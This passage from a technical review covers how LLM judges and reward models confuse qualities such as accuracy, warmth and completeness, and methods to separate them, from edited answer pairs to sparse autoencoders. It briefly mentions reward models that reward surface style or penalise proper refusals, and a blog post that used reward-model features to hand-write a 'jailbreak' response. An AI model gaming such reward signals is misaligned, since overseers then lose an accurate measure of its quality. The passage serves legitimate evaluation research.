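Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\gamma$ is a threshold that allows for one statement being easier to agree with than the other. The loadings $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_k$ measure how strongly each statement depends on its quality, and $\psi_i^2$ and $\psi_k^2$ are the error variances. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a version with seven possible answers instead of two, which also records how strongly the respondent prefers one statement.

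This format limits halo because a rater who likes response A can't agree with both statements. If her general impression makes both equally attractive, it doesn't affect her choice. But if the loadings are equal, only the difference between warmth and accuracy affects the choice, so an answer that is excellent on both looks the same as one that is poor on both. Simply counting how often each quality wins has a similar flaw, because every response gets the same total, so none can be above average on everything.

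Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recover the levels by estimating the loadings from many comparisons. Their simplest simulations used 1,000 respondents who each answered 12 or 24 pairs. The method works less well when the qualities are closely related and both statements are positive. If the statements are equally strong, a choice gives a quarter as much information about either quality when the qualities have a correlation of 0.5 as when they are unrelated, and a hundredth as much when the correlation is 0.9. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* warns that when two statements in a pair have similar loadings, researchers may have to fix the correlation between the qualities in advance. But a developer investigating factor collapse wants to find out that correlation.

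Pairing a positive statement with a negative one, such as "it recognises the patient's worry" with "its advice contains an error", helps reveal the overall level because the choice then depends on the sum of warmth and accuracy. However, a rater who likes the answer will now favour the positive statement for that reason alone, so her general impression no longer cancels out.

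## Testing with pairs that differ in one quality

If an LLM judge gives higher accuracy scores to more empathetic medical answers, the judge may be mistaken, or those answers may be more accurate on average. To test for a mistake, a developer can add a sentence of sympathy to an answer, leave every medical fact unchanged and have the judge score both versions. The two versions in this controlled pair are equally accurate, so a consistently higher accuracy score for the sympathetic one would be the judge's mistake.

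Comparing the average scores of existing answers can't show which quality a reward model is responding to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative responses contain more typos than positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment would still score the positive responses higher on average. A regression could correct for the typos only if someone had measured them. Editing only the sentiment of a response leaves its typos unchanged, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

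### Three edits to the missed-dose answers

In the missed-dose pair, a developer can correct response A's wrong interval by changing one number. She can also give the curt response B the warning it lacks, or add a sentence telling the patient that it is natural to worry. Suppose she makes these three edits for 100 similar questions, and an LLM judge scores every version from 1 to 5. Each row of this invented table is an edit, and each column gives the average change in one of the judge's scores:

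| Edit | Accuracy score | Completeness score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the interval in A | **+0.9** | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Add the warning to B | +0.3 | **+1.1** | +0.1 |
| Add a sentence of sympathy to B | +0.4 | +0.1 | **+1.2** |

The bold numbers show that the judge's scores respond to all three edits. If the judge also scored each quality independently of the others, the other six numbers would be close to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.8 between questions, each average has a standard error of 0.08, so the changes of 0.1 could be due to chance.

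Adding a sentence of sympathy changed no facts, but it raised the accuracy score by 0.4, nearly half as much as correcting a dangerous interval did. Correcting the interval also raised the completeness score by 0.4, which would be justified under a rubric that puts correctness and completeness on a single scale, as HelpSteer2's did.

Comparing scores along a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because every score in a row is for the same edit, whereas edits in different rows may differ in size. For example, one sentence may change warmth a lot, while a small correction to the interval may change accuracy only a little.

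Another column could hold a reward model's score, which would show what the model rewards. *DynaCF* (2026) describes such a test, which neutralises the formatting, length or tone of a preferred response and checks whether the reward model then scores it below the rejected one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits are worth testing because removing sympathy, for example, may lower the score more than adding it raises the score.

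To find out whether two edits affect each other, the developer also needs a version with both. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports such an experiment on reasoning, mathematics and programming questions. The researchers made three variants of each correct answer. One had a small edit that made it wrong, such as a different final number or operator; one had a harmless comment in front; and one had both. Making an answer wrong lowered its reward more than adding the comment did, and the correct answer scored highest in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. The comment was always the same line, so the result may not hold for other changes of style.

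### Which criteria LLM judges confuse

An early study built a large table of this kind. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect of a text, such as its grammar or its agreement with a source. GPT-4 applied them to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, following hand-written examples. LLM judges then scored the originals and the edited versions on 11 criteria. Here are some of the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores:

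| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Contradict facts in the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Swap the order of sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 took 2.78 points off the grammar score of texts whose only intended fault was a false statement. Its scores hardly changed when a sentence was missing or in the wrong place. A judge like this would mark response A down on nearly every criterion for its wrong interval but might not mark response B down for its missing warning.

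Forty annotators checked a sample of the edits. When they had detailed definitions of the criteria, 94.4% of their judgments matched the researchers' expectations about which criteria each edit should affect. The level of detail made much less difference to GPT-3.5, whose scores followed almost the same pattern with long and short definitions.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the intended damage but worse at ignoring it when scoring unrelated criteria. Prometheus, a smaller model trained as a judge, did worst at both. Hu and colleagues tried telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion, having them list the relevant faults first, and having them check their own work. None of these had a consistently large effect.

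Newer judges still mix up qualities. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested ten language models without editing any text, using texts that people had already scored on several qualities. They divided the texts into two groups: those with similar scores on every quality, and those with one score that differed from the rest. A judge that mixes up the qualities should do worse on the second group. For summaries, the correlation between GPT-5.4 mini's scores and the human scores was 0.20 lower in that group, averaged over four qualities.

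Part of this gap could come from errors in the human scores, which are more likely when one score differs from the rest. But annotators agreed with each other about equally in both groups, and an evaluator that checks summaries one fact at a time showed no significant gap. Both results suggest that the measure detects something about the judges. Telling three of the judges to ignore other qualities left their average gap almost unchanged. Deleting irrelevant remarks from their written reasoning before they gave a score reduced it only from 0.17 to 0.15.

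A researcher can also reverse the criterion instead of editing the response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test of this on 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one language model and 32.2% for responses from another. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not be true opposites. For example, an answer with no interval fails both "gives the right interval" and "gives the wrong interval".

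Researchers can also intervene on the judge. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) had a language model damage student essays on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, and recorded how 25 other models represented the original and damaged essays internally. They used the differences to calculate a direction for each criterion, then pushed the models' internal states along these directions as the models marked a damaged essay. Pushing along the matching direction raised the overall mark by only 0.0074 points more than pushing along another criterion's direction, under 2% of the total effect. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no instruction training, so larger chatbots might behave differently.

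### Whether a judge notices a change that matters

A judge that gave every answer 3 out of 5 would never be swayed by tone or length, but it would be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates. Invariance, $S$, is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, $R$, is the share of relevant edits that change it:

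$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

Neither $S$ nor $R$ means much alone, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1.

The team tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses. Relevant edits either broadened a claim (such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins") or stated it more strongly (such as changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves").

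Three people judged whether each edit made the claim go further, without knowing which sentence was the original. The team kept 246 of the 288 relevant edits and 96 of the 190 irrelevant ones. It asked seven LLM judges for grades and chose each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the relevant edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56%.

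Sensitivity was low partly because the test required high invariance. With a looser cut-off, the judges would have changed their verdicts after more of the relevant edits, but also after more of the irrelevant ones. Some judges also used so few distinct grades that there were few cut-offs to choose from. The judges still responded to the content of the claims, since they changed their verdicts after only about 5.5% of irrelevant edits.

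The judges caught 38% of edits that broadened a claim and 26% of those that made one firmer. All seven judges caught the broadening edits more often, although for one the difference was only 0.003. They noticed the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21%. But they noticed the removal of a condition, which also makes a claim firmer, more often than two of the four broadening edits. According to the abstract, telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overclaiming, but the team did not measure this.

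Changing "you may be able to take the next tablet now" to "take the next tablet now" in a medical answer removes one hedge. A judge that misses such edits could reward a chatbot for sounding certain, much as crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked errors in assertive answers.

Measuring agreement with public labels might not expose this weakness. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. Given both responses in a pair, these predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels in four public datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Picking the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time in RewardBench, on which the HelpSteer2 models scored above 90.

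These figures mean that a judge can agree with many of the labels without assessing what they are supposed to measure. The labels could still be correct, since a longer answer may also be more complete. The lowest figure, 54.7%, was for RM-Bench, which has every response in three styles and compares them in every combination so that style would not identify the winner.

### When two features always appear together

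The opposite experiment ties two features together while a model learns and separates them afterwards. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Deep Value Benchmark* to test whether language models attribute a person's choices to a value or to a superficial preference. In one kind of trial, a user always chooses an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would prefer a harm-avoiding, informal tool or a fair, formal one.

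Across 104,725 trials, nine models chose the option with the user's apparent value 30% of the time and followed the superficial feature the other 70%. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the rate only from 30% to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

Both explanations fit the examples perfectly, so a prediction based on formality isn't a logical error. The rate measures which explanation a model tends to assume. There is no human rate to compare it with. In the validation studies, people identified which option expressed a value 91% of the time, but only after being told the user's value. Language models also did well when told the value, so much of their difficulty seems to come from inferring it from choices.

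Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the models examples in a prompt rather than training them on the choices, and they did not test reward models. Their design could still be adapted to check one. A developer could train a reward model on pairs in which the accurate answer is always the formal one, then test it on pairs in which the accurate answer is informal and the inaccurate one is formal. If the model prefers the formal answer, the developer needs training pairs that separate accuracy from formality.

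### Controlled pairs as training data

Pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy can separate it from other qualities, because raters' choices between them depend on accuracy alone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes how to produce such pairs in bulk by having a language model worsen one attribute of an answer while changing the rest as little as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also uses edited pairs as training data to target particular biases.

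A developer can instead select pairs from a large pool of ordinary responses. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes questions to which the criterion might apply, and several models answer each one. An LLM judge then scores each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it meets the criterion and, without seeing the criterion, from 1 to 10 on overall quality.

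An activation test removes questions on which the criterion makes little difference. It compares the average overall score of answers that meet the criterion with the average for answers that don't, and keeps the question if the two differ by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. If the criterion is citing sources, for example, a request to write a poem would probably fail the test.

For each remaining pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the gap in criterion scores and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall scores. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the attribution ratio is

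$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

Suppose the criterion is "gives the correct interval". If two answers score 9 and 3 on the criterion and 8 and 5 overall, the gaps are 6 and 3, and the ratio is 1. If another two answers score 8 and 6 on the criterion but 9 and 4 overall, the gaps are 2 and 5, and the ratio is 0.4, which is below the cut-off of 0.6. Most of the second pair's overall gap must come from something other than the criterion.

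But a pair with a ratio of 1 can still differ in more than one quality. If the preferred answer in the first pair were also much warmer, the overall gap could rise from 3 to 6 and the ratio would still be 1. The method then ranks pairs by the ratio multiplied by $\Delta_B$, which equals the smaller of the two gaps. This favours pairs with large differences on both scores, including pairs that differ in several qualities at once.

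The method also keeps a pair only if the answer that meets the criterion has the higher overall score. If the judge prefers response A overall because it is warm and thorough, the method drops the missed-dose pair, even though response B gives the correct interval. The method can therefore discard the pairs that best separate the qualities.

Wang and colleagues used the selected pairs to train chatbots by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a chatbot to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model. They compared several ways of selecting pairs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using IFBench, a test of following instructions, and PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal work:

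| Pairs used for training | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random pairs from the pool | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Selected by overall score only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Selected by criterion score only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| Full method | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Using both scores worked better than using either alone. Without the attribution ratio, the results fell to 31.3 and 46.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

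Training on 20,000 pairs with the full method also beat training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 on all the general tests. The largest lead was in creative writing, at 74.5 against 59.0. On a medical test, 2,000 selected pairs did about as well as the 35,000 human-labelled ones. The selected pairs were useful training data, but none of these tests measures whether training on one criterion changed only that quality. The researchers could check this by applying the table of edits to the trained chatbot's answers and scoring each quality before and after training on a single criterion.

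### Edits that change more than one quality

Language models tend to improve or damage things they were told to leave alone. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of responses and then reverse it back. The reward model's scores didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos.

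Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second instead of the original. Suppose a curt answer containing typos gets a reward of 1.0. A rewrite that adds sympathy and fixes the typos gets 1.7, and a second rewrite that removes the sympathy gets 1.4. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would credit sympathy with 0.7. Comparing the two rewrites credits it with 0.3, because neither has typos.

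This correction assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the quality under test. Length often breaks the first assumption. Adding sympathy lengthens an answer and removing it shortens one, so the difference in length remains however many times the model rewrites the answer.

Adding a neutral sentence of the same length as the warning can help separate the effect of content from the effect of length. If adding the warning to response B raises its completeness score by 1.1 and adding an uninformative sentence raises it by 0.4, about 0.7 of the rise seems to come from the warning's content. But the judge may have marked down the answer with the uninformative sentence for padding. Completeness can't vary entirely alone, because adding information means either using more words or tightening the rest. Li and Chaturvedi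 mention relevance in summaries as another quality that is hard to isolate by editing.

Even padding a claim can change its content. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to lengthen claims without altering them, but it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67% of the first 46 items, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Revising the instructions three times didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 11%, but annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim. The team therefore excluded both kinds of edit that added length, so its invariance figure of 0.945 doesn't cover them.

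The questions given to human checkers need to be chosen carefully. In Huang and colleagues' study, two trained markers each compared 104 damaged essays with the originals and named the intended criterion every time. But they knew that each essay had been damaged on one criterion and only had to say which. Their perfect score shows that the main change was recognisable, but not that it was the only one. If the markers had rated both versions on every criterion, without knowing which was the original, their ratings could have revealed other changes.

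Edits can also produce text that no chatbot would write. One of Hu and colleagues' examples begins "Josh want to buying a tablet", and a judge that reacts strongly to so many errors may not react to the occasional mistake in a real answer. A fixed rule that changes one number is precise and leaves the text natural, but no such rule exists for adding warmth. A developer can check her results on unedited pairs that experts have matched on the other qualities. Those pairs may differ in ways nobody measured, so a result is more convincing when both kinds of test support it than when only one does.

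A model is a poor checker of its own edits. If a language model treats the wrong interval as correct, it may insert the error into response B as a correction, approve the result and later reward it as a judge. GPT-4 made Hu and colleagues' edits and was also one of the judges they tested. In the work on criterion-based selection, one model wrote the questions and gave both scores, although three other judges ranked a sample of 50 pairs similarly. Chen and colleagues used different model families to write, check and judge the edits, and left the final decision about each edit to people. For edits to advice about a missed dose, those people should include a pharmacist.

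## Extracting qualities from existing preference labels

Separate ratings and controlled pairs both require new labeling, which a developer with an archive of several hundred thousand overall choices may not be able to afford. She can't determine from the archive how much raters cared about accuracy or warmth, since different weights on these qualities can produce the same choices, but she may be able to use it to identify qualities worth asking about.

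Researchers have looked for candidate qualities in two ways. Some search a model's internal representations for directions along which the two responses in a pair differ. This lets them score every response, but it doesn't identify which quality a direction represents. Others show a language model the two responses and ask why someone might prefer one of them. The model's answer names a quality but gives no evidence that the quality affected the choice.

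### Turning principal components into rewards

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, call their method Decomposed Reward Models. They start with a trained reward model and keep its representation $\phi$ of each prompt and response (2,048 numbers in the smaller of their two models). For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtract the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's:

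$$z_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

A principal component analysis of these differences gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the differences vary along them. Each direction $w_k$ becomes a head, an output layer that scores a response as $w_k \cdot \phi$. The analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so the team uses both each direction and its opposite.

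To adapt the heads to a new user, the team takes a few of her choices, often only five, and calculates each head's average Bradley-Terry penalty $L_k$ on them. The head's weight is

$$\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

A head with a penalty of 0.3 therefore gets about 2.5 times the weight of a head with a penalty of 1.2. If a direction is unrelated to the user's choices, it and its opposite get similar weights and roughly cancel out.

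Luo and colleagues tested the heads on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a set of choices sorted into categories such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour. With the smaller model, Gemma-2B-RM, the best single head for humour picked the right response 0.964 of the time, compared with 0.690 for an ordinary head trained on the same 550,000 pairs. The best head for user-friendliness scored 0.798, compared with 0.506. When the team weighted 100 heads using five examples from each category, the results were as follows:

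| Method | Humour, Gemma-2B | All five categories, Gemma-2B | Humour, Llama3-8B | All five categories, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head, not adapted | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| Random heads (uniform), adapted | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.823 |
| Random heads (Gaussian), adapted | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.919 | 0.875 |
| Principal components, adapted | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 0.931 |

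### Why the components need not be preferences

Principal components are ordered by variance, and a quality can decide every choice even if the difference in that quality between the two answers barely varies from pair to pair. Suppose the chosen answer is always one point more accurate than the rejected one, while its warmth is two points higher in half the pairs and two points lower in the other half. Accuracy then predicts every choice, and warmth does no better than chance. But the difference in warmth has a variance of 4 and the difference in accuracy has a variance of 0, so the first component is warmth.

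Accuracy disappears in this example because the analysis centres the data, subtracting the average difference between chosen and rejected responses before looking for components. That average is the simplest estimate of what raters prefer. Luo and colleagues used the default settings of the software package scikit-learn, which centre the data.

Skipping the centring would not help much, because the components would then be the same even if every label in the archive had been assigned at random. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves the pair's contribution to the calculation, $zz^\top$, unchanged.

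Luo and colleagues argue that reward-model training leads to nearly the same equation as principal components, though they call the link approximate. For small score differences, they derive $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, $\lambda$ is a positive penalty on large weights and $c$ is a constant they leave unspecified. If $c$ were positive, the solutions would be principal components. But working through the approximation gives $c = -1/4$, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$. If the average difference $\bar{z}$ stays in and $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$, the same approximation gives

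$$w = 2\,(\Sigma + 8\lambda I)^{-1}\,\bar{z}$$

This solution shrinks the average difference most in the directions where pairs vary most, which are the ones principal component analysis ranks first.

Perpendicular directions do not have to be separate qualities either. If accuracy and warmth vary equally and tend to rise together, the components are their sum and their difference. In the Gemma model, one head was best for both humour and user-friendliness, and another for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each head responds to. The name "humour" came from the test set, not the archive.

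Choosing the best of many heads also inflates the score. The paper describes the heads as the top 100 directions in one place and as 50 directions with their opposites in another. The humour scores fit a test of 84 examples, on which 0.964 is 81 right answers and 0.690 is 58. If there were 200 heads (100 directions and their opposites) and each gave independent random answers, the best would score about 0.65. Luck therefore can't explain 0.964, but it could explain smaller leads, such as 0.885 against 0.817 for linguistic creativity, where the heads were probably already better than chance.

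The adapted results avoid this problem because five examples set the weights and the method was then scored on the whole category. They support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A reward model's representation contains information about humour that its single score hardly reflects, and a handful of examples is enough to extract it. Principal components do this better than random directions, but on Gemma-2B the better set of random heads achieved almost three quarters of the gain from principal components. Part of the advantage over the single head must come from the five examples, which the single head did not use.

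The representation also came from a reward model, which had already been trained on preference labels. That may be why the first component did slightly better than the trained head on general tests. When an ordinary chatbot, Gemma-2-9B-it, replaced the reward model, the adapted components scored 0.796 on RPR, compared with 0.746 for a trained head and 0.630 for random heads. The paper reports a 26% improvement over the trained head, but the improvement is about 7% over the trained head and 26% over random heads.

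### Heads that learn from overall choices

Instead of calculating the heads, a developer could train several on the choices, but they may all learn the same thing. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models in which a component called a router sets each head's weight based on the prompt. They trained five heads on choices derived from Reddit votes. The conventional version gave every head nearly equal weight on every prompt, and the heads' outputs had an average correlation of 0.59.

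The team then added penalties that pushed the router to rely on few heads per prompt, use all the heads across the data, and keep their outputs uncorrelated. The average correlation fell to 0.01. To measure each head's coherence, the team calculated what share of the 50 prompts on which it had the most influence belonged to its main subject area. This share rose from 60.8% to 84.8%, while accuracy at predicting choices fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The separated heads were also easier to adapt. With 50 examples of a new preference, they gained 25.8 points on RPR, compared with 9.6 for the conventional version.

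The subject areas were cooking, fiction, academic questions and professional questions. These describe what the user asked about, so a head for cooking questions can still mix accuracy with warmth.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers from a few active features at a time. Each feature is active in only some cases, so people often find it easier to name than a principal component. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to each of seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*.

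The researchers started with the difference between the text embeddings of responses A and B. An autoencoder rebuilt each difference from a dictionary of 32 features, with about four active per pair. GPT-5 then looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the responses differed. To check each description, a smaller model judged which response fitted it better in 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with its values. They used the preference labels only in the last step, when they regressed the choices on each feature while holding length constant.

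These are some of the associations they found, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

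On average, about 20 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed the description check. When the team replaced the autoencoder with principal components of the same differences, about five passed. This is another reason not to expect people to be able to name what a principal component means, although the embeddings came from a different kind of model than the one Luo and colleagues used. Even the autoencoder's names are rough, since the average correlation between a feature and its description was only 0.33. Movva and colleagues advise treating the names as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

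Their evidence that the features matter is the best in this line of work. The features predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair that A won above one that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

Some of the Community Alignment annotators also wrote explanations, which the autoencoder had never seen. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. But it also found that 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features, so the judge was fairly generous and the 27-point gap is the useful figure. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

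In LMArena, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one response properly declined a harmful request and voters chose the other. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 most extreme examples and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. Developers can therefore correct part of a preference dataset without collecting new labels, if they have looked at the pairs and decided which response is better.

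The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples. Annotators tended to choose against environmental advice, though three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the team concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. The annotators were judging relevance, but a reward model trained on their labels might score environmental advice lower even for a user who had asked for it.

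The number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many qualities people distinguish. On the Community Alignment dataset, a dictionary of 32 features gave 24 distinct ones with reliable descriptions, while a dictionary of 128 gave 72.

For a medical chatbot, the method's most serious gap is accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Two answers that differ only in the interval they give between doses will have almost the same embedding. In the missed-dose pair, the method might well pick up the reassurance and the warning in response A, but probably not its wrong interval.

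The internal states of a language model may contain more information about correctness. *SparseRM* (2025) reports that four of the ten features most useful for predicting preferences on TruthfulQA concerned whether a statement was right. One was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". A feature with that description could respond to text that is wrong or to text that calls something wrong, and telling which would require examples of both. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built directly on such features. GPT-4o named the features, and the researchers sorted them by whether they rose or fell with human preference. An earlier blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes using features that affect a reward model's score to write a "jailbreak" response by hand.

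### Asking a language model for the reasons

Language models can also propose reasons for the choices directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis et al. (2025), compresses a set of choices into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues found that their own method identified more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the preference against refusals, which the written principles missed.

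In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. For each vote, they showed GPT-4o both responses, told it which one the user had preferred and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. GPT-4o grouped them into 230 categories, and the team kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the votes. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and concision in 15%. Accuracy might have appeared more often if the prompt had not asked about style.

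The 21 categories cover 89% of GPT-4o's 4,469 preferences. The abstract wrongly describes this as capturing over 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. Vodrahalli and colleagues don't report how many votes the categories would predict, and their analysis doesn't follow individual voters.

Fifty raters checked GPT-4o's reasons. Each saw 20 pairs, learned which response had won and selected the likely reasons from six options: GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four reasons from other pairs, and "other reason(s)". Raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they were explaining someone else's vote. A reason written for the pair in front of them will usually sound more plausible than one written for a different conversation, whether or not it influenced the voter.

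A stronger check would be to tell GPT-4o the wrong winner in half the pairs. If raters accepted its explanations just as often, that would suggest it can justify any result. For example, if it were told that response A won the missed-dose comparison, it could credit the answer's thoroughness, warmth, or even accuracy.

Training gives some independent support for the categories. When Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on the votes in one category at a time, nearly 40% of the categories produced a significant improvement on the matching criterion, as scored by an LLM judge. Training on "concise" votes shortened the responses by 60%, so the votes in that category evidently tended to favour shorter answers.

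*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes each choice by five preference features, with the options for each fixed in advance. For each of 10,000 pairs, GPT-4o picked one of five options under each feature: style, tone, harmlessness, the user's background knowledge and informativeness. It had to pick a tone even if tone had played no part in the choice. "Accuracy" was an option only under harmlessness, so GPT-4o could not pick it together with safety or morality. The preference labels came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, so GPT-4o was explaining another language model's preferences.

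Kim and colleagues don't report whether people checked GPT-4o's picks or how many choices the picks explain. They report that a classifier could predict the picks from the prompt with an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.69. Accuracy was highest for informativeness, but GPT-4o had picked "depth" for 65% of the original pairs in that category, so always guessing "depth" would do nearly as well. The features were still useful for their intended purpose of stopping a chatbot from drifting towards a single style over repeated rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chatbots, the full method won 15.2% of comparisons, compared with 11.6% when the team assigned features at random.

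### Dimensions that people can read and edit

In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options without being told which one anyone chose, so that it isn't explaining a known result. It condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, each with a description of both ends, such as "wordy" and "concise". An LLM judge compares options on every dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches the scores for each dimension.

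The method produced 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including concision, structure, clarity, depth and emotional resonance, but not accuracy. Together they captured 6.2% of the variance in the differences between responses, about a seventh of what 15 principal components would capture. Their average independence was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means a dimension is uncorrelated with the others. The team calculated this score after making the directions perpendicular, so the named dimensions may overlap more. The team did not test these dimensions on people's choices between responses.

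The tests with people covered moral dilemmas (450 participants) and films (449), with 20 choices each. A model limited to ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one limited to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It also did as well as a model limited to ten principal components for films and better for dilemmas, although the named dimensions captured only about half as much variance. This is direct evidence that the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that matter most to people.

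Some participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they could keep or remove each of three statements about their preferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". For dilemmas, this raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. For films, it made no detectable difference (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that drew on their corrections. People can therefore endorse a description of their preferences that predicts their choices no better, which is a reason to be cautious about any check that relies on someone rating an explanation as plausible.

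### From candidate qualities to measured ones

A developer with an old archive of preference labels can use these methods to list candidate qualities. For a medical chatbot, the list might include reassurance, headings, hedged wording and refusals to discuss a dose. The developer should add accuracy by hand, since the methods based on text embeddings are likely to miss it. She should also add completeness if the list contains only a vague "thoroughness".

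She can also use the feature scores to choose which pairs to have labelled when her budget is small. When Movva and colleagues wanted to learn whether individual annotators preferred paragraphs or lists, they learned more from conversations with extreme values of that feature than from the same small number of random ones. The developer could search the archive for pairs in which one answer is much more reassuring, and ask a pharmacist to find those in which the other answer is more accurate.

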